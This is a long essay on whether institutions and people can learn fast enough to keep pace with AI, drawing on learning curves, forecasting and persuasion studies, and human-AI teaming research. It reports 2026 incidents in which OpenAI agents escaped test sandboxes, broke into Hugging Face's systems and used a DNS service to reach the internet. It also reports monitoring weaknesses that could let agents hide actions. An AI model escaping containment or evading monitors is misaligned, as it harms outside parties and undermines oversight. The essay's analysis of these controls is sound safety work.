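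A 20 per cent chance within about two years is hardly a sceptical position by ordinary standards, and Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan in either case. Christiano did the most to discredit the chimpanzee argument, but he never took this to mean that there was plenty of time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now sees a one in three chance that, unless companies slow down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

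People can also partly choose how fast AI improves itself. Kaplan writes that, because researchers are still unsure how to make AI reliably do what people intend, they must avoid letting it improve itself without human oversight. One proposal is for companies to agree on limits based on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But this measure doesn't capture gains from the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so AI that improved itself mainly through that stage could become much more capable without reaching the limit.

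### What the cultural account changes

This makes the chimpanzee argument much weaker. Franklin's sailors had the same brains as the Netsilik and still starved, so better brains gave humans their power only after many generations had accumulated skills. Prehistory therefore gives a company no reason to expect that making its model slightly cleverer will produce a leap like the one from termite sticks to rockets. AI models have also already learned from much of what humans have written, and they can't gain that knowledge a second time.

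Facts about apes don't affect the argument from AI research, which depends on how much AI speeds up the work and how quickly the work gets harder. METR's study, despite the redactions, is better evidence on this than anything in the fossil record.

But the cultural account makes one route to a jump more plausible. If humans became powerful because they stopped losing what each person learned, then an AI that kept what it learned on every job and passed it on to other systems could gain a great deal at once. This makes premise 1 harder to dismiss for anyone who gives the cultural reply to premise 2.

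## How quickly institutions learn

Organisations already retain what a worker learns on a job after the job ends, which current AI systems do poorly. A hospital that once gave a patient the wrong blood can require a second nurse to read the label, and nurses hired ten years later will make that check without having heard of the patient. Institutional learning is a lasting change that an organisation or government makes to its rules and routines in response to experience. The cultural reply needs institutions to learn quickly, because no individual can decide how a company tests its models or what the law requires of it.

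### Routines, records and rivals

A car factory provides some of the clearest evidence that an organisation can store knowledge outside its employees' heads. In 2013 the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson reported that defects per car fell by about 70 per cent in the first two months after the factory began building a new model. When a second shift started work, its defect rate was almost immediately as low as the first shift's. The first shift had evidently put many of its lessons into the tools, the records and the order of the work, where newcomers could use them, though workers still have to learn the rest through training.

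Lessons spread less easily between organisations than within them. Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple followed 36 pizza shops and found that a shop's costs fell as other shops with the same owner gained experience, but not as shops with other owners did. Competition still spreads some of this knowledge, because a shop with a better routine takes customers from its rivals until they copy it or close. Governments face much less of this pressure, because few people emigrate over slow public services.

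### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a pattern that researchers later found in many industries. Each time a factory doubles the total number of aircraft it has built, the labour needed for one more falls by a fixed share, which was about 20 per cent in Wright's case. The formula for this learning curve is

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

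where b = −log₂(1 − s), and s is the share saved with each doubling. A saving of 20 per cent gives b = 0.32. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the eighth 51,200 and the hundredth about 22,700.

In the formula, n is the total number of aircraft built, not the number of years. A factory that builds ten a year doubles its total in the second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four. To cut its costs 13-fold, the factory would have to multiply its total output by nearly 2,900. AI developers now cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score by that much in about a year. Some of the gain attributed to practice in the formula comes from buying better machines.

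The learning curve overstates how quickly governments learn, even more than it does for factories, because governments do many of their most important jobs rarely. A parliament may write one major law on AI in a decade, so it has far fewer chances to improve than a passport office, which repeats its routine a million times a year.

### Forgetting

Organisations also lose what they have learned. When Lockheed cut production of its TriStar airliner in the 1970s, the labour needed for each aircraft rose again. The economist Lanier Benkard estimated that the company's production experience lost about 40 per cent of its value a year. For American shipyards in the Second World War, Argote, Sara Beckman and Epple estimated that experience lost about a quarter of its value every month, which would leave only 3 per cent after a year without new production. Peter Thompson later re-examined the shipyards'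 records and found much slower forgetting, so the rate is uncertain even in the best-known case.

Forgetting limits how much experience an organisation can build up at a constant rate of output. Suppose a factory builds five aircraft a month and loses 4 per cent of its experience a month, which is close to Benkard's rate. Its experience stops growing at the equivalent of 125 aircraft, where the monthly loss is also five. If orders halve, that limit also halves, and each aircraft eventually takes 25 per cent more work. Henrich's model has the same balance of gains and losses, but here it occurs inside one firm. Forgetting is also a reason to hold fire drills, because a company that uses its emergency routine only in real emergencies will carry it out badly.

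### Electricity and computers

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and did not provide more than half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened.

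Factory owners had good reasons to electrify slowly. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. The big savings came from giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines in the order of the work. But this required a new building, and managers and workers had to learn new jobs.

Computers took less time but followed a similar pattern. Intel began selling microprocessors in 1971, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

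AI reaches people much faster than electricity did, because they can use it on phones they already own. But having a tool is different from reorganising work around it. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures come from an August 2024 survey and are surely too low now, but the gap between them is still a reason not to measure a technology's effect by counting its users.

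### Why slow organisations may also slow AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, who count tools as part of human ability, find the slowness of institutions reassuring. If AI changes the world mainly through hospitals, factories and courts, its effects will spread slowly when those institutions adapt slowly. A court that needs ten years to learn how to supervise AI may need the same ten years to start using it for anything important. On this view, comparing how fast new models appear with how fast legislatures act is a mistake, because institutions have to adopt a model before it changes much.

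Narayanan finds limits on speed at every stage of developing and adopting AI. A model that passes the bar exam may still be useless to a law firm if it invents cases, so developers have to make products reliable. Self-driving cars took decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. Once a product works, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to change. In 2016, for example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain the growth.

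Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the argument on 10 November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities does. The title refers to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, while many people who want to protect existing professions take only the obstacles seriously. Few take both seriously, as Kapoor and colleagues do.

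Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. If discovery takes four years and trials take eight, instant discovery shortens the wait only from twelve years to eight. They think the analysis should start from this limit, and they ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could make testing faster.

This version is more convincing than one that relies on institutions being slow. But it is less reassuring, because people would have to remove the obstacles that were supposed to give them time. Kapoor and colleagues want both serious institutional reform and more resilience, meaning a society better able to absorb shocks. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected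 the papers that leading AI agents wrote. If the gap lasts, AI will help less with redesigning a hospital than with proving a theorem, because nobody can quickly check whether a redesigned hospital works better.

### The reward for removing the slow step

It is hard to rely on slow human steps when competitors gain by removing them. Suppose an insurer takes 80 hours to settle a claim, with 72 spent gathering facts and 8 on a manager's review. Dropping the review would save only a tenth of the time. If AI then gathers the facts in one hour, a claim takes nine hours, and dropping the review makes the insurer nine times as fast. The review is as useful as before, but it now takes up most of the time, so the insurer has a stronger incentive to drop it.

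Competition can still take years to spread a practice. If insurers without a review start with 1 per cent of the market, and their sales double each year relative to everyone else's, they will have half the market after six or seven years. That is slow compared with AI but much faster than the spread of electric motors. The change could be faster still if established insurers drop their own reviews as soon as they see they are losing market share.

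Law can keep a human step in place by requiring it of everyone. A drug company can't skip clinical trials to beat its rivals, even if the trials are slow. This is harder when countries compete, because they have no common regulator. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for a slowdown, but President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and said that the United States was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

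AI companies face the same pressure. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with staff, but wanted rival companies to join it. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that reaching agreement with them might be difficult. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asks governments for measures that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. This request suggests that the market does not already reward caution.

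### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice paused training on its own, which makes 2026 a good test of how fast an AI company can learn. In July, models in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An internal software service failed on 4 July, and staff began treating the failure as a security incident the next day. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on 20 July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

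The company then paused some training for two weeks and announced stronger safeguards on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Delaying the biggest run was expensive, so it is better evidence that the company changed its mind than a statement of concern would be.

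On 20 September, 33 days after the announcement, an agent escaped again. It was working on a search task and had no permission to use the internet, but it could reach a service that translates web names into numeric addresses. It used this service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

The rules that followed the pause are a better candidate for institutional learning than the pause itself, because a pause ends. OpenAI published them on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes them in detail. OpenAI now trains frontier models without internet access, behind several separate barriers, and has its strongest models keep trying to break through them. A model must also pass a safety review before it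 moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

The biggest change may be in how OpenAI stops a model. In September the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A central system called Control Room can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists it under 9 November, 50 days after the escape. Because Control Room works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program, nobody has to have learned the lesson personally, as with the second shift at the car factory.

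These rules have been in force for only weeks, though, and much of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Staff from METR and three other outside organisations have since begun assessments inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If these assessors can publish unwelcome findings, that will matter more than the 35-second halt.

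Other parts of the response are still promises. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that structured safety documents should be required before a frontier training run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. But the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

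Knowledge can be slow to reach the people who need it. While OpenAI was testing its defences, its agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it was dangerous, but they had not released a new version. The repair became available months later, when the developers published an ordinary release after the agents found the flaw.

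The July attack also exposes a gap in the argument that slow adoption protects society. In its 2025 form, the argument rested on the premise that risks, like benefits, come mainly from AI that people deploy. The main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it reached Hugging Face without any customer having adopted it. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A hospital that adopts AI cautiously may wait years for the benefits and still have little protection from an agent that gets in through a security flaw. Kapoor and colleagues' call for resilience is therefore more urgent than their claim about slow change might suggest.

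### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. By mid-October the White House task force responsible for it had adopted a charter, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on some. Each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January dates for reviews by company boards and for control standards, which are due by the end of that month.

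So it took 65 days to set a schedule for the promised measures, which in early December are still only promised. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. Hiring an auditor will be a concrete step, but a company can still ignore the auditor's reports. The accord will have changed practice if an auditor's objection delays a model the company wanted to release.

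### A framework within a year

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This request is further from being put into practice than the White House accord, whose signatories have made promises.

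A year would be very quick for a broad agreement. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had hardly considered. Governments can move faster when an accident has frightened them and the agreement is narrow. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, they negotiated a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents that took effect that October. But it mainly obliged countries to tell each other about accidents, which is much easier to accept than independent oversight of a valuable industry.

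OpenAI recommends that governments set some safeguards now and keep strengthening them as they gain experience. The company has an obvious interest in rules that start modest. Still, the learning curve supports this approach, because a government that revises a small rule every few months gets far more practice than one that spends years on a single treaty.

### Delays counted in models

OpenAI set out the safeguards GPT-6 Astra needed in *Path to Astra*, then launched the model in early September 2026. By 17 November, about ten weeks later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That interval is a rough unit for measuring institutional delays.

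| Response | Delay | Delay in ten-week model intervals | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restarts training offline | 11 days after the September escape | 0.2 | In use |
| OpenAI's central halt system | 50 days after the escape | 0.7 | In use |
| OpenAI publishes its full rules | 59 days after the escape | 0.8 | In use, with safety cases unfinished |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | 93 days after signing | 1.3 | Promised |
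| Control standards under the accord | 124 days after signing | 1.8 | Promised |
| Global framework | One year after Guterres's call | 5.2 | Requested |

OpenAI responded within one interval, the national government needs one or two, and the UN would need about five even if every country agreed on time. OpenAI had an advantage because it could change its own computers without asking anyone. Its September pause fell between the two Astra releases and evidently didn't prevent the second from coming out ten weeks after the first. We can infer little from an 11-day pause about whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

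The unit is debatable because companies choose their own version numbers. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, thirteen months before GPT-6 Astra, so a framework agreed within a year would fit between the two releases. Epoch AI's capability index avoids this problem, and at the recent pace its top score rises each year by most of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An institution that reviews its rules once a year therefore has to write them for models considerably more capable than the ones it has seen. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews its governance framework at least once every 12 months, though it must also update the framework when a model's capabilities change materially.

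Falling prices are another difficulty for Guterres's timetable. If AI keeps getting cheaper at its recent rate, systems that only a few companies can afford to run in November 2026 will be affordable to many more a year later. A framework negotiated around six companies may need to cover hundreds by the time governments sign it.

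## People using AI compared with AI alone

A rule that keeps a person in charge of an AI system is easier to defend if the person also improves the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people usually will. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute has a section headed "Human ability is not constrained by biology", which contradicts premise 2 of the slowness argument.

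Narayanan and Kapoor think that what matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI is another of these tools, so the fair comparison is with a person using AI rather than with an unaided person. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than people using it.

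Taken literally, this claim is almost impossible to refute, because people using AI can always at least match the system by copying out its answer. It bears on human ability only if the person adds something to the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim testable by admitting one exception, chess, and naming two fields in which they expect AI not to outperform people.

### What happened in chess

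In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, because the computers caught the kind of mistakes that had given Kasparov his advantage. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which program to trust and which moves to examine further.

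For some years, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. The programs kept improving, and at some point in the 2010s having a human partner stopped being an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human in such a team can now do little better than defer to the machine.

Narayanan and Kapoor put this down to speed. Chess rewards long, fast calculation, but most work doesn't. When a task does need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in control of the whole system. In many other fields, they think trained people are already about as good as anyone can be, because the remaining errors come from chance and, as with fair coin tosses, no machine could predict them.

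On this basis, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Forecasting

The usual human standard for AI forecasting is the superforecaster, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone who proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with AI using the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance to an event that then happens is off by 0.2 and scores 0.04. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

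In October 2025, the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The following spring, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected that AI would close it around November 2026. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and the best one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

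*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives October's scores on a forecasting index where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always giving a 50% probability. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning a little over 61.

The institute acknowledges a large flaw in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue with each other and revise. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair, especially as Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was mainly about teams.

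Good Judgment also notes that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some AI systems may be repeating the judgment of human crowds. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rates in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the AI's estimate of the chance of a cut fell below 90 per cent, while superforecasters stayed at 100 per cent. Rates were cut, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill.

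The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a better test, because people and AI answer the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026, 173 AI bots answered forecasting questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus ran 62 of the bots, and the makers of the other 111 competed for $50,000. Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the ten best bots and compared them with the pooled forecasts of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions that both groups answered.

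The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which on a yes-or-no question means they gave the true outcome roughly 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25, or about 1 per cent less. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the latest round, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did so in the summer.

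The prediction has held so far, since AI has matched trained people without clearly passing them. Many of the questions are about business or technology rather than geopolitics, and all of them resolve within months. But the gap, which had not steadily narrowed through mid-2025, almost vanished within a year. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that chance sets the limit, the bots' scores should now level off near the professionals', whereas continued gains would mean the professionals were never close to the limit.

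de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a reason to expect further gains. A year earlier he had judged that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he changed his mind after working with an AI forecasting company. AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. To answer one question, the company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville now thinks that human forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they have no time to do.

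Forecasters may lose work to AI systems that are only as accurate as they are. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A charity that could never have hired such a team can ask an AI system which of twenty districts is likely to flood, and it has no reason to pay for people who are equally accurate. Alexander adds that researchers still need to find out how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers usually need answers to such questions.

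### Persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies disagreed about whether AI was more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger opponents than those studies used. Participants rated their agreement with a British political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

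The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
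|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching raised the debaters' own results by about one point, which could be chance. None of the 275 people in these groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

The AI was more persuasive because it wrote more, and faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right in one respect, since at the same pace the AI was no more persuasive than a champion debater. But they also argued that speed matters in few fields outside games like chess, yet it accounts for the AI's lead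 in persuasion, and de Neufville considers it AI's main advantage in forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, however, was about people acting against their own interest, and people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy. In a further experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed tests of this kind because people often give to charity of their own accord.

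Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, which is a reason not to infer behaviour from the debating results.

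An experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the prediction. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and Anthropic's Claude was better than paid human persuaders at talking them into wrong ones. The quiz-takers lost only a little money, and only because the AI had misled them about the facts.

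None of these experiments got people to do something they knew would seriously harm them, and an ethics committee would hardly allow one that tried. The prediction therefore stands, but it covers less than it seems to, because people can be influenced without knowingly harming themselves. For example, a lobbyist who wants a law changed only needs to convince legislators that the change is a good idea.

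### When a person improves on the machine

Most of these studies set people against AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about people working with it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on such combinations in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did somewhat worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involve choosing between options. Tasks such as writing looked more promising, but far fewer experiments covered them.

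The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used older AI. The pattern is still a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because people using AI often did worse than they would have by just copying its answers.

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor who would get 75 right alone reviews each case. The doctor overrules the AI twelve times, correcting four of its mistakes and changing eight correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so together they get 86 right. The doctor knew some things the AI missed but couldn't reliably tell which cases they applied to.

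Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Those who could use the model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the group without it, so the physicians who could use it got little benefit from a model that outperformed them.

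A combination beats the AI only if the person contributes information or catches errors that the AI does not, and also knows when to defer. For numerical estimates, the first condition has an exact form. Let σ_A be the typical size of the AI's errors and σ_H the typical size of the person's. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If neither side errs consistently in one direction, the best weighted average of the two gives the person some positive weight only when

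ρ < σ_A / σ_H

Suppose an AI's forecasts of a party's vote share are typically off by 4 points and a political reporter's by 6. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average of the two forecasts is typically off by 3.6 points. Averaging the AI's forecast with one from a second, equally accurate AI gives a typical error of 3.95 points if the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.95. The reporter therefore improves the forecast more than the second AI does, despite being less accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the same pattern in real forecasting groups.

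The formula also shows that a person whose accuracy stays the same can stop being useful as the AI improves. Suppose the reporter and the AI read the same polls, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The reporter still helps a little when the AI is 4 points off, but when the AI is only 2 points off, the ratio falls to 0.33 and the reporter adds nothing. To remain useful, the reporter would need a source the AI lacks, such as long conversations with voters who don't answer pollsters.

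Medical diagnosis offers good evidence that combining people and AI helps when they make different errors. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined physicians' answers to more than 2,100 written cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models, because when the models missed a diagnosis, a physician often got it right. A fixed rule combined the answers, so no one had to decide when to defer. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and more accurate ones would leave physicians fewer mistakes to correct.

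Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published in *Science* on 22 October, reports a much wider gap between doctors and AI. General physicians and an AI system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80 per cent of the time and the physicians 47 per cent.

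Microsoft did not test physicians who could use the same AI, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would improve on it. The AI got 83 in 100 of the hard cases right and 17 wrong, so a doctor would have to correct more mistakes than they introduced. A doctor who followed their own opinion whenever they disagreed with the AI would be back at 36 per cent, the doctors' score without it. One who overruled it only with strong evidence, such as a symptom the patient had not mentioned to the AI, might do better than the AI alone.

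Deciding in advance who handles which case helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers fact-checking AI conversations let an AI rate the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. This was 3 per cent more accurate than the AI alone, because people did better than the AI on the cases they were given. Showing them all the AI's output, including its reasoning and verdict, made the results worse. A hospital might similarly do better to ask for a doctor's second opinion before the doctor has seen the AI's answer.

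The person's own ability matters too. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams without AI to 14 with access to one of four models. The participants' abilities predicted how well the teams with AI did, but the models' benchmark scores did not. With so few teams, this is only suggestive, but it fits the 2005 chess tournament, which the two amateurs won through their skill at using the machines.

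### When the person has nothing to add

In chess, a human partner went from giving a computer a real advantage to adding nothing in roughly fifteen years. The same change may be happening faster in forecasting. Nobody has shown that every field will follow, and people who can touch a patient or question a witness have information that an AI system may not get. But the reply based on cumulative culture has to allow for the possibility that AI alone will overtake people using AI in one field after another.

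Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that biology does not limit what people can do with their tools, but the person's role changes. A cyclist pedals and steers, while a train passenger only chooses where to go. The passenger travels faster, and nobody thinks trains have superseded their passengers, because trains take them where they want to go.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a case that illustrates why this work is necessary. A bakery used AI to help predict the next day's sales. The forecasts became more accurate and the bakery threw less away, but it also sold less. Somebody had to notice that accuracy was not what the bakery ultimately wanted, and they could do so without predicting sales better than the AI.

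The baker could notice because sales figures are easy to read. A health minister choosing between two vaccination programmes has to rely on forecasts of their effects. If nobody in the ministry can tell a good forecast from a bad one, the choice is only as good as the AI's advice. If the AI is also more persuasive than any official, it may influence the minister's goals as well as how to achieve them. The minister would still sign the order but would no longer have the decisive role, which is what supersession means.

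It therefore matters in which fields people stop being able to improve on AI. This is safe in chess because nobody needs chess to supervise anything else, but people use forecasting, diagnosis and the reading of computer code to check AI systems' work. Once people can no longer improve on AI in those fields, a rule requiring human approval will catch few mistakes, even if a government passes it in time. The cultural reply would then depend on whether people can learn enough from AI systems to keep judging their work, and the results of the debaters' eight hours of coaching are not encouraging.

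## Can people learn what machines discover?

Coaching against an AI barely improved the debaters, but each had only a few hours, and the experiment ended before anyone could learn from them. In a culture, a few people who learn a machine's discovery can pass it on to the rest, who then keep it even if the machine breaks. If nobody can learn it, people can use the machine's answers only while they have the machine.

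### An experiment that took the machines away

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a discovery can outlast the machine that made it. They recruited 1,155 people online to play a game for money. Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 stops joined by 30 links. Each link added 400, 200, 100 or 0 points to the player's score, or subtracted 50. Players could see only the links leading out of the stop they were on.

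Most people take the highest-scoring link at each move, which earns at most 2,000 points from ten links worth 200 each. The links worth 400 lie deeper in the network, and a player has to take at least three losses to reach them. Three losses followed by seven 400-point links give 2,650 points. A player who follows this route has −150 points after three moves, when someone taking the highest-scoring links may have 600, and takes the lead only on the seventh move. Every network was new to the player, so memorising a route did not help.

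Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations consisted only of people. In the other fifteen, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later generations were human. The machines were small neural networks that had learned the game by trial and error. In about five minutes, a machine could make 20,000 practice runs, while a person worked through six of the game's networks.

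Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them and then tried the network themselves. Afterwards they solved four new networks, and the next generation could watch their moves.

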